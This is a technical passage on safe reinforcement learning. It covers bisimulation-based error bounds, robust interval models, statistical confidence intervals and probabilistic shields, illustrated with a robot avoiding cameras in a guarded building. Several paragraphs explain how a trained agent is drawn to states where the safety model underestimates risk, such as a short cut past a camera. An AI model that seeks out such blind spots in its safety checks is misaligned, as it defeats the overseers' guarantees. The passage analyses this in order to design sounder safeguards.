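Filters and shields both depend on the abstract model's transition probabilities. Abstraction error is the difference between those probabilities and the ones the robot encounters at the low level. Even a small error matters in a long task, because it can affect every step.

### Running the model and the robot together

Total variation measures how far apart two probability distributions are. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In the doorway example from the first section, the model's probabilities were 0.5 for staying put, 0.4 for getting through and 0.1 for capture. The real probabilities were 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The total variation is 0.05, the difference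 in the probability of capture.

Suppose that, from every low-level state, the real robot's distribution over next abstract states is within ε of the model's in total variation whenever both follow the same option. Suppose also that the model and the robot start in the same abstract state and run side by side with linked random draws.

The overlap between two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If their total variation distance is ε, the overlap is 1 − ε. For the doorway, it is 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.95. With probability 1 − ε, a single draw from the overlap sends both processes to the same abstract state. Otherwise, each process draws separately from the rest of its own distribution. Linking the processes this way doesn't change the risk of either, because each still moves with its own correct probabilities.

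If both land in the same abstract state, the abstract policy chooses the same option for both, and the argument repeats. After k steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, so they have parted with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. While together, they pass through the same abstract states, so either both violate the constraint or neither does. The real robot can commit a violation that the model avoids only if the two have parted. Therefore

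low-level violation probability ≤ verified violation probability + 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

This argument requires a constraint that depends only on the sequence of abstract states, and an ε that covers every low-level state the robot might be in, however it got there. If the robot circles in a room and never finishes its option, that also counts as an error, because the model gives that outcome a probability of zero.

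### Long tasks

Suppose PRISM has verified a violation probability of 0.05 over 100 steps. With ε = 0.001, the bound at the low level is 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145, almost three times the verified figure. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.060. The next table gives the added term for other numbers of steps.

| ε | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
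| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 |

When the term is small, it is approximately k × ε. A designer who wants to keep the added risk to 0.01 or less therefore needs an error of at most about 0.01 / k per step, so a task with ten times as many steps requires one-tenth the error per step. Options help because k counts only abstract steps, and policy A takes eight.

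Bian and Abate prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one state is safe forever, while another leads to failure with probability ε at each step. After k steps, their failure probabilities differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The same difference arises when a designer overlooks a hazard, such as a camera that has a 0.001 chance of detecting the robot at every step.

An error this small can be hard to detect from a single run, even when the real risk is almost three times as high as the model's. Bian and Abate also consider an observer who sees one run and guesses which of two equally likely processes produced it. The best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole runs. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, d is at most 0.095, so the observer is right at most 55% of the time.

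### The bound in the guarded building

Suppose the designer verified policy A with the hidden-strip probabilities, but the robot crosses in direct view and otherwise behaves as the model assumes. Two of its eight options cross a guarded doorway, each with an error of 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and the other six have no error. If the designer applies the largest error to all eight options, the added term is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

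The side-by-side argument also works when each step has its own error. The probability that the two processes diverge is then at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for policy A. The true increase in the probability of capture is 0.18.

| Added probability of capture in direct view | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| bound with the largest error at every option | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
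| bound with a separate error for each option | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| true increase | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The bound with separate errors is tight enough to be useful. If the owners know that the robot never crosses in direct view, the error at each crossing under policy A is at most 0.05. The added term is then at most 0.0975, so the robot reaches the goal with probability at least 0.9025 − 0.0975 = 0.805, which satisfies the constraint. The bound with one error for all eight options would add 0.34, which is too much to show that policy A satisfies the constraint.

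### Averages over merged states

Suppose one abstract state merges two low-level states, one risky and one safe. A visit to the risky state leads to a violation with probability 0.2, and a visit to the safe state never does. In the designer's data, one visit in ten was to the risky state. The averaging formula used to build the abstract model gives a risk of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02 per visit, or about 0.10 over five visits.

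The average is correct for the behaviour in the data, but training can change that behaviour. If the risky state gives more reward, the trained agent may go there every time. Its risk is then 0.2 per visit and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 over five visits.

Using the model's average error can make the bound on risk too low. The model is wrong by 0.18 in the risky state and by 0.02 in the safe one, or by 0.036 on average. With the average error, the bound over five visits is about 0.26, far below the true risk of 0.67. With the largest error, 0.18, the bound is 0.73, which is above the true risk.

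The agent has no information about the abstract model, but it can still end up where the model is wrong. It learns which of the merged states gives the most reward, so it will be drawn to any state that gives a high reward because it is dangerous, such as a short cut past a camera. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 2 points. The risky state then has an expected penalty of 0.4 per visit, so the agent prefers it if its reward is more than 0.4 higher than the safe state's. In the York building, learning reduced the error because the three strips gave the same reward and capture ended the mission. A designer can't count on this when a risky state's extra reward outweighs the expected penalty.

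The search for an abstract policy can also favor policies whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose two routes both have a true risk of 0.10, but the designer estimates one at 0.05 and the other at 0.15. If the limit is 0.08, only the first passes, so the search returns the route with the underestimated risk. The more candidates the search compares, the more likely it is that the best-looking one scores well partly because of an error.

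The designer can remove the averaging error by giving the abstract state the risk of its worst member, 0.2. But with a limit of 0.25, the agent may then visit the abstract state only once, since two visits have a risk of 0.36. An agent that always used the safe state within it could have made any number of visits without a violation.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) applies this cautious approach to policies that choose actions at random. For each abstract state, the program finds the lowest and highest probability of each action among the merged states. It then computes the highest probability of failure within k steps that these ranges allow, and Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability is never higher. Simple versions of the method gave ranges too wide for the bounds to be useful, so the program splits abstract states whose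 members behave too differently. In the example above, a split would separate the risky state from the safe one, and the designer could then permit unlimited visits to the safe one.

### Approximate bisimulation

Two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar if they have the same labels and an exact abstraction can merge them. *Robust PCTL Model Checking* (D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen, 2012) uses the dice game craps as an example. A player who has to roll another 4 before a 7 has the same chance of winning as one who has to roll another 10 before a 7, so a model can merge the two states. Two more merges of this kind reduce the game's nine states to six. But probabilities estimated from recorded games would almost never be exactly equal for 4 and 10, so the two states would no longer be bisimilar.

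In the version of approximate bisimulation that Bian and Abate use, with tolerance ε, two matching states must have the same labels, and for any set of states that one can move into, the other must move into matching states with a probability at most ε lower. They prove that the distributions of k-step runs from two such states differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ in total variation. They also show that an abstraction has this guarantee if it merges states only when their probabilities of moving into any collection of abstract states differ by at most ε, and uses one of the merged states to represent the rest.

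D'Innocenzo and colleagues use approximate bisimulation to decide when a model-checking result carries over to the original system. They tighten every probability limit in the formula by d, an upper bound on how much the probabilities in the two models can differ. For P≥0.75 [ F goal ], the designer checks P≥0.75+d [ F goal ] on the abstract model. If this tightened formula holds, the original system satisfies the original constraint. If the relaxed formula, with the limit 0.75 − d, fails, the original system violates the constraint. If the tightened formula fails but the relaxed one holds, the check is inconclusive and the designer needs a more accurate model. The result for policy C carries over only if d is at most about 0.03, and the result for policy A only if d is at most about 0.15.

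Bian and Abate show that the 2012 paper's definition of similarity, which is weaker than theirs, can fail badly. It compares only the probabilities of entering whole groups of states, and it counts a chain of similar neighbours as one group. For example, a robot moves through a corridor with 101 positions. From position 0 it always gets out at the next step, from position 100 it never does, and the probabilities for neighbouring positions differ by 0.01. With ε = 0.01, all 101 positions form one group. A door into position 0 and a door into position 100 therefore count as similar, although the probability of getting out within two steps is 1 from the first door and 0 from the second.

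One of the paper's formulas for the margin is ε(m + εr)ᵏ⁻¹, where m is the number of groups and r is the sum of their radii. A group's radius is the number of links from its most central state to the state furthest from it. In the corridor example, m = 4 and r = 51, so the formula gives a margin of about 0.045 for two steps, but the true difference is 1. The designer therefore has to check the tolerance between every pair of merged states, not just between neighbours.

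The paper's other formula gives a margin that doesn't keep growing with the length of the run, provided that the influence of the chain's starting point gradually fades. This condition excludes tasks like the guarded building, where the robot stays forever at the goal or in captivity. Where it ends up depends on what happened earlier, so the effect of an early error never fades.

### Runs without a fixed length

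The formula P≥0.75 [ F goal ] has no time limit, and the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ approaches 1 as k grows. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, present a better bound for such formulas. If two states are approximately bisimilar, their probabilities of ever reaching a target differ by at most

ε × E[N]

where N is the number of steps until the run either reaches the target or can no longer reach it, and E[N] is its expected value. States from which the target is out of reach must have a label of their own, so that nobody merges them with the others.

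In the doorway example, ε is 0.05. The robot leaves the doorway with probability 0.5 at each step, so E[N] is 2 and the bound is 0.1. The true difference is also 0.1, since the probability is 0.8 in the model and 0.7 in reality. Over 20 steps, the earlier bound is 0.64. Spork and colleagues use a similar example to show that the new bound can't be improved in general.

The new bound also helps with long tasks. If ε is 0.001 and missions last 20 steps on average, the error adds at most 0.02 to the risk, even if some missions last hundreds of steps.

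If the expected length of a run has no limit, a tiny error in the model can raise the probability of violation from 0 to 1. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, compare a state that the process never leaves with one that it leaves with probability ε at each step. The two are bisimilar when ε = 0, but for any ε > 0 the process eventually leaves the second state with probability 1. A robot that waits indefinitely in a hall would face this problem if the model had no camera there but the real hall had one that rarely worked.

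Fatmi and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test for merging. Two states pass if the random draws of two runs, one started from each state, can be linked so that the runs reach the same state with probability 1, after which they can stay together. For states that pass, small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small differences in behaviour. Their algorithm finds these states in polynomial time, which lets a designer identify merges that are dangerous when the probabilities are uncertain.

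*On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) shows that a small change to the transition probabilities can also cause a jump in the difference between states that already differ slightly. In its main example, the behavior of two states differs by at most 0.05, and the difference stays within 0.1 after small changes to the transition probabilities. For another pair in the same chain, an arbitrarily small change makes the difference jump.

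### Bounds on lost reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly studied how much reward an agent loses by planning with an abstract model. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, take the best policy for the abstract model, apply it in the full task, and compare its value with that of the best possible policy. If the merged states have optimal Q-values within ε of each other for every action, the loss is at most

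2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The bound holds for any weights in the averaging formula, because the merged states are all nearly alike.

With γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.005. If the designer instead merges states whose rewards and transition probabilities agree within ε, the bound becomes 2ε(1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where n is the number of low-level states. For a task with 14,976 states, like the guarded building, this bound is useful only if the probabilities agree to within about three billionths. In experiments, Abel and colleagues found that approximate abstractions made tasks smaller with a limited loss of reward.

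A policy can commit many more violations and lose only a little reward, because it can make up for them by earning more elsewhere. In Mason's experiments, for example, the risk-seeking robot with k = −0.9 earned only 3% less than the robot with the filter for policy C, but its probability of failing to reach the goal was 0.53, compared with 0.22 for the filtered robot.

A bound on lost reward limits violations only if the reward includes a penalty for them. Suppose each violation reduces the reward by c, a policy's total value falls by at most L, and its other rewards rise by at most G. The probability of violation can then rise by up to (L + G) / c. With L = 0.1, G = 2 and c = 10, it could rise by up to 0.21. Raising c lowers this bound if L stays the same, but L may also grow because a larger penalty magnifies the effect of model errors.

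An undiscounted reward can make the value equal the probability of a violation, just as the first section made it equal the probability of reaching the goal. But the formulas of Abel and colleagues divide by powers of 1 − γ, which is zero without discounting, so they give no finite bound.

### Tighter bounds

The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value can differ between a model and the real task, usually in proportion to ε. The side-by-side argument gives a smaller bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference at step t is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the discounted sum of the differences is at most γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))]. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is about 50 out of a possible 100, while the linear approximation, γε / (1 − γ)², gives 99.

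*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that cannot be improved in general, and shows that the original lemma is the best linear approximation to this bound for small errors. The two bounds differ most when ε is large or γ is close to 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that further progress requires training models differently rather than analyzing the same errors more sharply.

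These bounds are tight for the worst task that fits the assumptions, but often loose for a particular task. Bian and Abate tested their bound on a simple weather model in which humidity could take any value between 0 and 1. They divided this range into 1,000 intervals and computed the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days as 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability was 0.3658, so the actual error was about a seventh of the bound.

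Much of the slack comes from treating every separation of the model and the robot as a violation. An exact formula for the difference multiplies three quantities at each step and adds up the results: the probability that the real robot gets to that step, the error there, and how much the error changes the model's probability of success from then on. For policy A in direct view, this gives

1 × 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.18

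The first crossing has a factor of 0.95 because, even in the model, a robot that enters the room still has to get out. If an error only moved the robot between two equally safe rooms, the last factor would be zero, so the error would add nothing to the risk. The designer can compute this factor from the abstract model, but the probability of reaching each step depends on how the trained robot behaves.

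A bound can also stay constant over time if small differences shrink as the system runs. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (2026) proves such a bound for systems in which runs from nearby starting points converge under the same inputs, as the temperatures of two similar rooms do under the same heating. The bound limits the expected distance between the outputs of the system and its abstraction at each step. The probability of a violation at some point in a run can still grow with the run's length, because each step brings another chance of a large deviation.

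## Abstract models that carry error bounds

With the bounds in the previous section, a designer verifies a policy on a model with exact probabilities and then adds an allowance for error. A robust model instead includes the error by giving each transition a set of possible probabilities, usually an interval. A policy passes only if it satisfies the constraint for every choice of probabilities from these sets.

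### The worst case

A robust model works like a game. The agent picks an action, and then an adversary picks the transition probabilities from the set for that action. The adversary is only a device for the calculation, and it stands for what the designer doesn't know. Let x(s) be the risk of ever reaching a bad state from s when the agent acts as safely as possible and the adversary as harmfully as possible. It equals 1 in a bad state and 0 in any state from which no bad state can be reached. For every other state,

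x(s) = min over a of [ max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · x(s′) ]

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities after action a in state s. If every set contains a single distribution, this is the ordinary calculation for an MDP. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the extended version robust dynamic programming. PRISM can run it on interval models.

Take the robot in the doorway from the first section. Suppose the designer is unsure of the three probabilities and uses intervals instead:

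| Outcome of one step | Interval | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|
| stays in the doorway | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 |
| gets through to the goal | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
| captured | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 |

The adversary can't choose the worst end of every interval, because the probabilities must add up to 1. It starts with the lower ends, which add up to 0.75, and gives the remaining 0.25 to the worst outcomes first. Capture goes up to its limit of 0.15. The rest goes to staying in the doorway, where the robot has to face the camera again. The risk of capture is therefore

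x = 0.15 + 0.55x

which gives x = 1/3. The robot is certain to reach the goal with probability at least 0.67, compared with 0.8 in the exact model, so it fails the constraint P≥0.75 [ F goal ].

Now suppose the doorway also has a side exit, where the robot is captured with probability exactly 0.24 and otherwise reaches the goal. The recursion now takes the smaller of 0.24 and 0.15 + 0.55x. Starting from zero, it gives 0.15, then 0.2325, and settles at 0.24. The robust policy takes the side exit and passes the check, with a guaranteed probability of 0.76 of reaching the goal. In the exact model the main way through looked safer, with a risk of 0.2, so the intervals have changed both the robot's choice and the result of the check.

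The recursion assumes that the adversary can choose from each set independently, which can make the model too pessimistic. Suppose a single guard stands at the doorway to either room B or room C, and the robot's risk per crossing is 0.15 at that doorway and 0.05 at the other. A robot that visits both rooms crosses each doorway twice, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.85² × 0.95² ≈ 0.65, wherever the guard stands. With independent intervals, the adversary can put a guard at both doorways, and the guaranteed probability drops to 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52. The designer could link the two sets, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that finding the best policy for a model with linked sets is NP-hard in general.

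### From samples to intervals

A designer who can sample a transition many times can calculate an interval for its probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. After n independent trials, the true probability lies within

h = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed frequency, except with probability δ. At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01.

Suppose the designer sends a test robot through the hidden strips in hall B and the cameras detect it in 5% of crossings. Policy B makes four such crossings, so its estimated probability of reaching the goal is 0.81. The next table gives the guaranteed probability for two sample sizes.

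| Test crossings per doorway | Half-width h | Highest risk per crossing | Guaranteed probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.0051 | 0.055 | 0.80 |

The policy fails the 0.75 constraint with the small sample and passes with the large one. The estimate is the same in both rows, but the designer can be more certain of it with the large sample. The half-width is proportional to 1/√n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many crossings.

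The number of test crossings a policy needs in order to pass depends mostly on its margin. If the observed frequencies match the true hidden-strip probabilities, policy A passes after about 380 crossings per doorway, policy B after about 7,000 and policy C after about 30,000.

Hoeffding's inequality gives unnecessarily wide intervals for rare events because the width doesn't depend on the observed frequency. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. Its upper end is the risk at which the probability of seeing so few detections would be δ/2. With 50 detections in 1,000 crossings, the interval runs from about 0.034 to 0.071, and policy B fails by less than 0.01. Policy B would pass with about 1,200 crossings, instead of the 7,000 needed with Hoeffding's inequality.

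The 99% confidence level applies to each interval separately. Policy B uses two doorways, and the chance that at least one of their intervals is wrong is at most 0.01 + 0.01, so the confidence that both are right is at least 98%. For all four guarded doorways, it is at least 96%. This rule, called the union bound, doesn't require the estimates to be independent.

To keep 99% confidence that all four intervals hold at once, the designer can give each interval a δ of 0.0025. At 1,000 crossings, the Hoeffding half-width then grows from 0.051 to 0.058. With a thousand transitions instead of four, it would be 0.078, because the number of transitions enters the formula only through a logarithm. A large model therefore needs more data mainly because every transition needs its own samples.

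### A shield for an unknown task

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, whose budget rule appeared in the section on shields, combine these techniques to build their shield. The designer first samples the outcomes of every action in every abstract state and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition. A program then runs the worst-case recursion on the resulting robust model and builds the shield. Finally, the agent learns with the shield on.

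Samples alone can't prove that a transition is impossible, because a rare one may not have occurred yet. The designer therefore has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for any that do. Suppose the minimum is 0.05 and the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to 0.96. An unseen outcome could then have a probability of at most 0.04, which is below the minimum, so it is ruled out.

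The shield differs from the one for exact models in one respect. After each step, the expected new violation budget must be no larger than the present one for the worst probabilities in the set:

max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · b(s′) ≤ b(s)

Suppose the budget is 0.10 and an action has two outcomes, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that knew the outcomes were equally likely could assign them budgets of 0.05 and 0.15. The robust shield rejects this because the adversary can raise the second outcome's probability to 0.6, which gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11. If the agent keeps the first budget at 0.05, it has to lower the second to about 0.133. If it assigns 0.10 to both outcomes, the uncertainty doesn't force it to lower either budget.

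The shield exists only if the worst-case risk at the starting state is within the limit. If too few samples leave the intervals too wide, no policy meets the limit and the designer has to collect more data.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield sound if every policy it permits stays within the limit under every choice by the adversary. They call it optimal if, for every policy that is safe in this sense, it permits one that earns at least as much reward. They prove both properties for the robust model, though optimality requires the earlier condition that the abstract history identifies the low-level one.

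In practice a program stops the recursion before it reaches the exact answer, so the second property holds only approximately. Suppose the computed risks are too high by at most d, and the computed risk at the start is m below the limit. The loss of reward is then at most 2B · d / (d + m), where B is the largest possible absolute value of the total reward. With d = 0.001 and m = 0.05, the loss is at most about 4% of B.

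The soundness theorem for an unknown task follows directly. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, the real task is one of the adversary's possible choices, so every policy the shield permits is also safe in the real task. The intervals are all correct with a chosen joint confidence, such as 95%, which covers the whole of training and everything afterwards.

The theorem on reward takes more work. The best policy for the real task might exceed the limit in the robust model, because the adversary can choose worse probabilities than the real ones. Call the possible excess e. Suppose there is also a very cautious policy whose worst-case risk is below the limit by κ. An agent that tosses a coin before each run, and follows the cautious policy with probability

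r = e / (κ + e)

stays exactly within the limit. With e = 0.01 and κ = 0.04, r is 0.2. The best policy then exceeds the limit by 0.01 on 80% of runs, and the cautious one stays below it by 0.04 on the other 20%, so the two cancel out. The loss of reward is at most 2B · r. With one-tenth of the excess, r drops to 0.024.

The excess e is at most the largest error in the model's transition distributions times the expected number of steps until a run is decided, similar to the previous section's bound for runs without a fixed length. However, the paper's general formula for that number of steps gives enormous values, such as 10¹¹ for a model with ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1. The theorem still guarantees that the loss disappears as the data accumulate, but it is little help in estimating the loss for a given sample, so the experiments are important.

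### Results with learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on three tasks, with two versions of each. In the first task, an agent fills a video buffer, and in the main version it must limit how often it uses the fast setting. In the second, the agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid that contains bombs. In the third, a Pac-Man game on a map with 28 free cells, the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. The coins alone have 2²⁸ possible arrangements, but they don't affect safety, so the abstract model leaves them out and has only 4,624 states.

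The limit on the probability of a violation was 0.05 in the ordinary Pac-Man game and 0.5 in a slippery version, where one move in ten goes in the wrong direction. One version of the grid task required that, with probability at least 0.99, an agent that hits a bomb gets to a medic within ten steps and stays there for another step.

The researchers compared four shields. One had the true probabilities, and another treated the observed frequencies as exact. The other two used robust models with a joint confidence of 95%, one with the list of possible transitions and one without. The number of samples for each action in each state ranged from 10 to 20,000.

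In the grid, the robust shield without the list had to allow for 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 possible transitions, so each interval could have at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of being wrong. By Hoeffding's formula, the intervals are therefore about twice as wide as the interval for a single transition at 95% confidence.

Both robust shields kept the agent within the limit at every sample size for which they could be built. With few samples, the agents were much safer than required and got lower returns. With more samples, their returns rose close to those of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. In slippery Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield existed.

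The shield based on observed frequencies often earned high returns, including in Pac-Man, but with small and moderate samples it frequently broke the limit. This can happen because an action with a true risk of 0.1 causes no violation in ten trials about 35% of the time. The shield then records a risk of zero, deducts nothing from the budget and allows the action without limit. Even at 95% confidence for that transition alone, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for no violations in ten trials is 0.31, so the robust shield would deduct heavily from the budget until it had more data.

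The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem that the robust shields are safe. Each evaluation ran only 15 episodes. An agent with a violation probability of 0.10, twice the limit in Pac-Man, would complete 15 episodes without a violation about one time in five. Averaging over training and three random seeds helps, but the experiments would not reliably reveal a small breach of the limit. They do show the frequency-based shield's large breaches and how quickly the returns recover.

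### What the confidence level leaves out

The 95% accounts only for the error from an unlucky sample, and it applies only if the state mapping is a valid abstraction. Merged states must have the same labels and available actions. They must also meet the condition for an exact abstraction, except that for each action they need to share a set of possible probabilities instead of a single distribution.

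The model of the guarded building fails this test because of the three strips at each doorway. Suppose the designer tests 100,000 crossings in the hidden strip and gets an interval of 0.045 to 0.055 for the risk per crossing. If the trained robot then follows policy B in direct view, its risk is 0.15, far outside the interval. It reaches the goal with probability 0.52, although the designer had calculated a guarantee of 0.80. More samples would make this worse in one way, by narrowing the interval around the wrong value.

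After 100,000 crossings in each strip, the designer could restore the guarantee by widening the interval to 0.045–0.155, which covers all three strips in hall B. But even policy A would then fail, as with the earlier direct-view figures, with a guaranteed probability of 0.71.

The confidence level also assumes that the task doesn't change after sampling. If the guards replace a camera or clean its lens, the confidence level no longer applies to the old intervals. Similarly, if the samples come from a simulator, as they did in these experiments, the intervals cover the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from the real ones.

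Finally, the assumed minimum probability can be wrong. If the designer assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the model may exclude a camera that detects the robot once in a thousand crossings, even though that camera could detect the robot during a long mission.

### Neural networks and continuous states

Intervals can also describe merged states without being estimated from samples. Bacci and Parker, whose cautious bounds appeared in the previous section, use intervals to check a trained neural network in an environment that responds to each action in a known, non-random way. Their program samples points in a region of the state space only to decide whether and where to split it, so the bound on the probability of failure holds with certainty for the modelled environment.

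The bound depends heavily on the shapes of the regions. For a policy that keeps a ball bouncing for 20 steps, rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure, while octagons gave zero in about the same computing time. For a car that had to keep its distance for seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.62 (coarse rectangles, 29 minutes) to 0.031 (finer octagons, 152 minutes). A high bound may therefore result from a crude abstraction of a safe policy. Computing time also grows quickly with the number of steps. With a three-hour limit, the longest horizon Bacci and Parker could check was usually between 6 and 20 steps.

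Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) treat continuous movement with random disturbances in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*. They divide the state space into regions and define each abstract action by a target point. An action is available in a region only if the controller can aim at the target from every position in it. Where the system lands then depends only on the disturbance, such as the wind acting on a drone, so every position in the region has the same transition probabilities. They compute intervals for these probabilities from samples of the disturbance. This design makes merging the positions in a region valid from the start, provided the model of the movement is right.

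### The cost of caution

Critics often object that robust models prepare for a world much worse than the real one and leave the agent unable to do anything useful. Results with small samples support this objection. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent collects the data itself, and the program updates the intervals and the shield during learning. In one task, the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. It earned a reward of 8.27 with the robust shield and 19.86 with a shield that used the true probabilities. The final policies were about equally safe, violating the rule in 3.9% of episodes with the robust shield and 4.5% with the other. An agent without a shield earned 30.35 but violated the rule in 99.2% of episodes.

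When the shield blocks an action because data on it are scarce, the agent cannot collect more data on that action, so it stays blocked. The researchers got around this by letting the agent's random exploratory moves, one step in twenty, ignore the shield, which leaves those steps unprotected. Their standard intervals also had no statistical guarantee. A version with guaranteed intervals needed more data and sometimes stayed too imprecise to be useful.

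A cautious shield, which assumes the worst case in each interval, can make the agent less safe. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early on and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. The shield then kept the agent on that route, because less explored routes had wide intervals and looked worse. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the shield's threshold of 5%. A shield that assumed the best case in each interval let the agent explore more and led to a safer policy.

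Other results count against the objection. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) built shields from a fixed set of recorded runs that the agent could not add to, using Hoeffding intervals with a joint confidence of 90%. It combined the shields with two algorithms that try to improve on the policy that produced the recordings, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With small datasets, both algorithms earned more on average with a shield than without one. In a Pac-Man maze, the worst ten runs with the shield did better on average than the full set of runs without it, at every dataset size.

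The shield raised the rewards because these tasks penalized entering an unsafe state, and a learner with little data often overestimated the value of dangerous actions. On a frozen lake, an 8 × 8 grid with holes, the shielded policies were so cautious with small datasets that they avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With larger datasets, they did as well as the policies without a shield. A robot that had to satisfy P≥0.75 [ F goal ] would have failed with the small datasets, even though it avoided the holes.

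The objection is therefore strongest when the agent has to gather its own data under the shield. It is weakest when the designer can sample every transition in advance, as in the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, and this explains much of the difference in returns.

The amount of testing needed also depends on how close the policy is to the limit. With Hoeffding intervals at 99% confidence, the designer of the guarded building needs about 380 test crossings for policy A, and the camera would detect the robot in about 19 of them. Policy C needs about 30,000 crossings at each of its two doorways, with about 3,600 detections in total. Both tests are easy to run in a simulator. With the real cameras, the designer could test policy A in a few days, but would probably have to give up policy C's extra flags.

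## Errors in reading the abstract state

More test crossings narrow the intervals in a robust model, but they don't help a robot whose position estimate is wrong. Every filter and shield described so far looks up its rule by abstract state. In the York simulations, the robot had its exact position and flags. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues receives only the mapped abstract state, and their guarantee assumes that state is correct. A real robot has to estimate the abstract state from cameras, wheel sensors or a neural network, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

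Under the version of policy A that visits room B, the robot collects flags D and B and returns to hall B. The correct option is then "go to hall A", and the filter closes the guarded doorways. But if the flag sensor has missed flag B, the reading is "in hall B with flag D", and the option for that state is "go to room B". The filter closes the doorway to hall A, which is the only way to the goal, and opens the doorway with the camera. If the sensor registers the flag on a second visit, the robot has made four guarded crossings instead of two, and its probability of reaching the goal falls from 0.90 to 0.81. If the sensor never registers the flag, the robot can't leave that end of the building, and the probability is zero.

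A momentary error does little harm when it blocks a safe step, since the robot can usually try again, but it is enough to let the robot take a forbidden one.

### Random errors and fixed errors

Suppose the abstract policy keeps the robot out of room A, and the position reading at that doorway is wrong one time in 1,000. A wrong reading places the robot in the middle of the hall, where a step north is harmless, so the filter allows the step. If the robot tries to enter on 20 steps of an episode, it gets in at least once with probability

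1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02

Over 100,000 training episodes, that is about 2,000 episodes in which the robot enters a room that the filter was supposed to close.

This calculation treats the errors as independent. If they come in bursts, the figure can be lower. A sensor that fails for one whole episode in every 1,000 has the same error rate per reading, but lets the robot in during only 0.1% of episodes.

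Errors tied to a place are much worse. For example, glare from a window might make the reading wrong every time at one spot beside the doorway and almost never elsewhere. The average error rate over the building can still be one in 1,000, but the robot gets through the doorway whenever it goes to that spot. If room A holds a reward, training will tend to bring the robot to that spot, just as it favours states where the abstract model is too optimistic.

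The designer therefore needs an error rate for each position. Being 95% confident that the rate at one position is below 0.001 requires about 3,000 readings there without an error. All 234 positions in the building would require about 700,000 readings, though the positions beside forbidden doorways matter most.

### Putting the error rates into the model

If the designer knows how often the readings are wrong, the abstract model can include the errors. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and the neural network with a table that gives, for each true state, the probability that the network reports each possible state. The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong answers on test images. The method needs representative images for every state. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural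 Perception* (2025) estimates a separate table for each environment condition.

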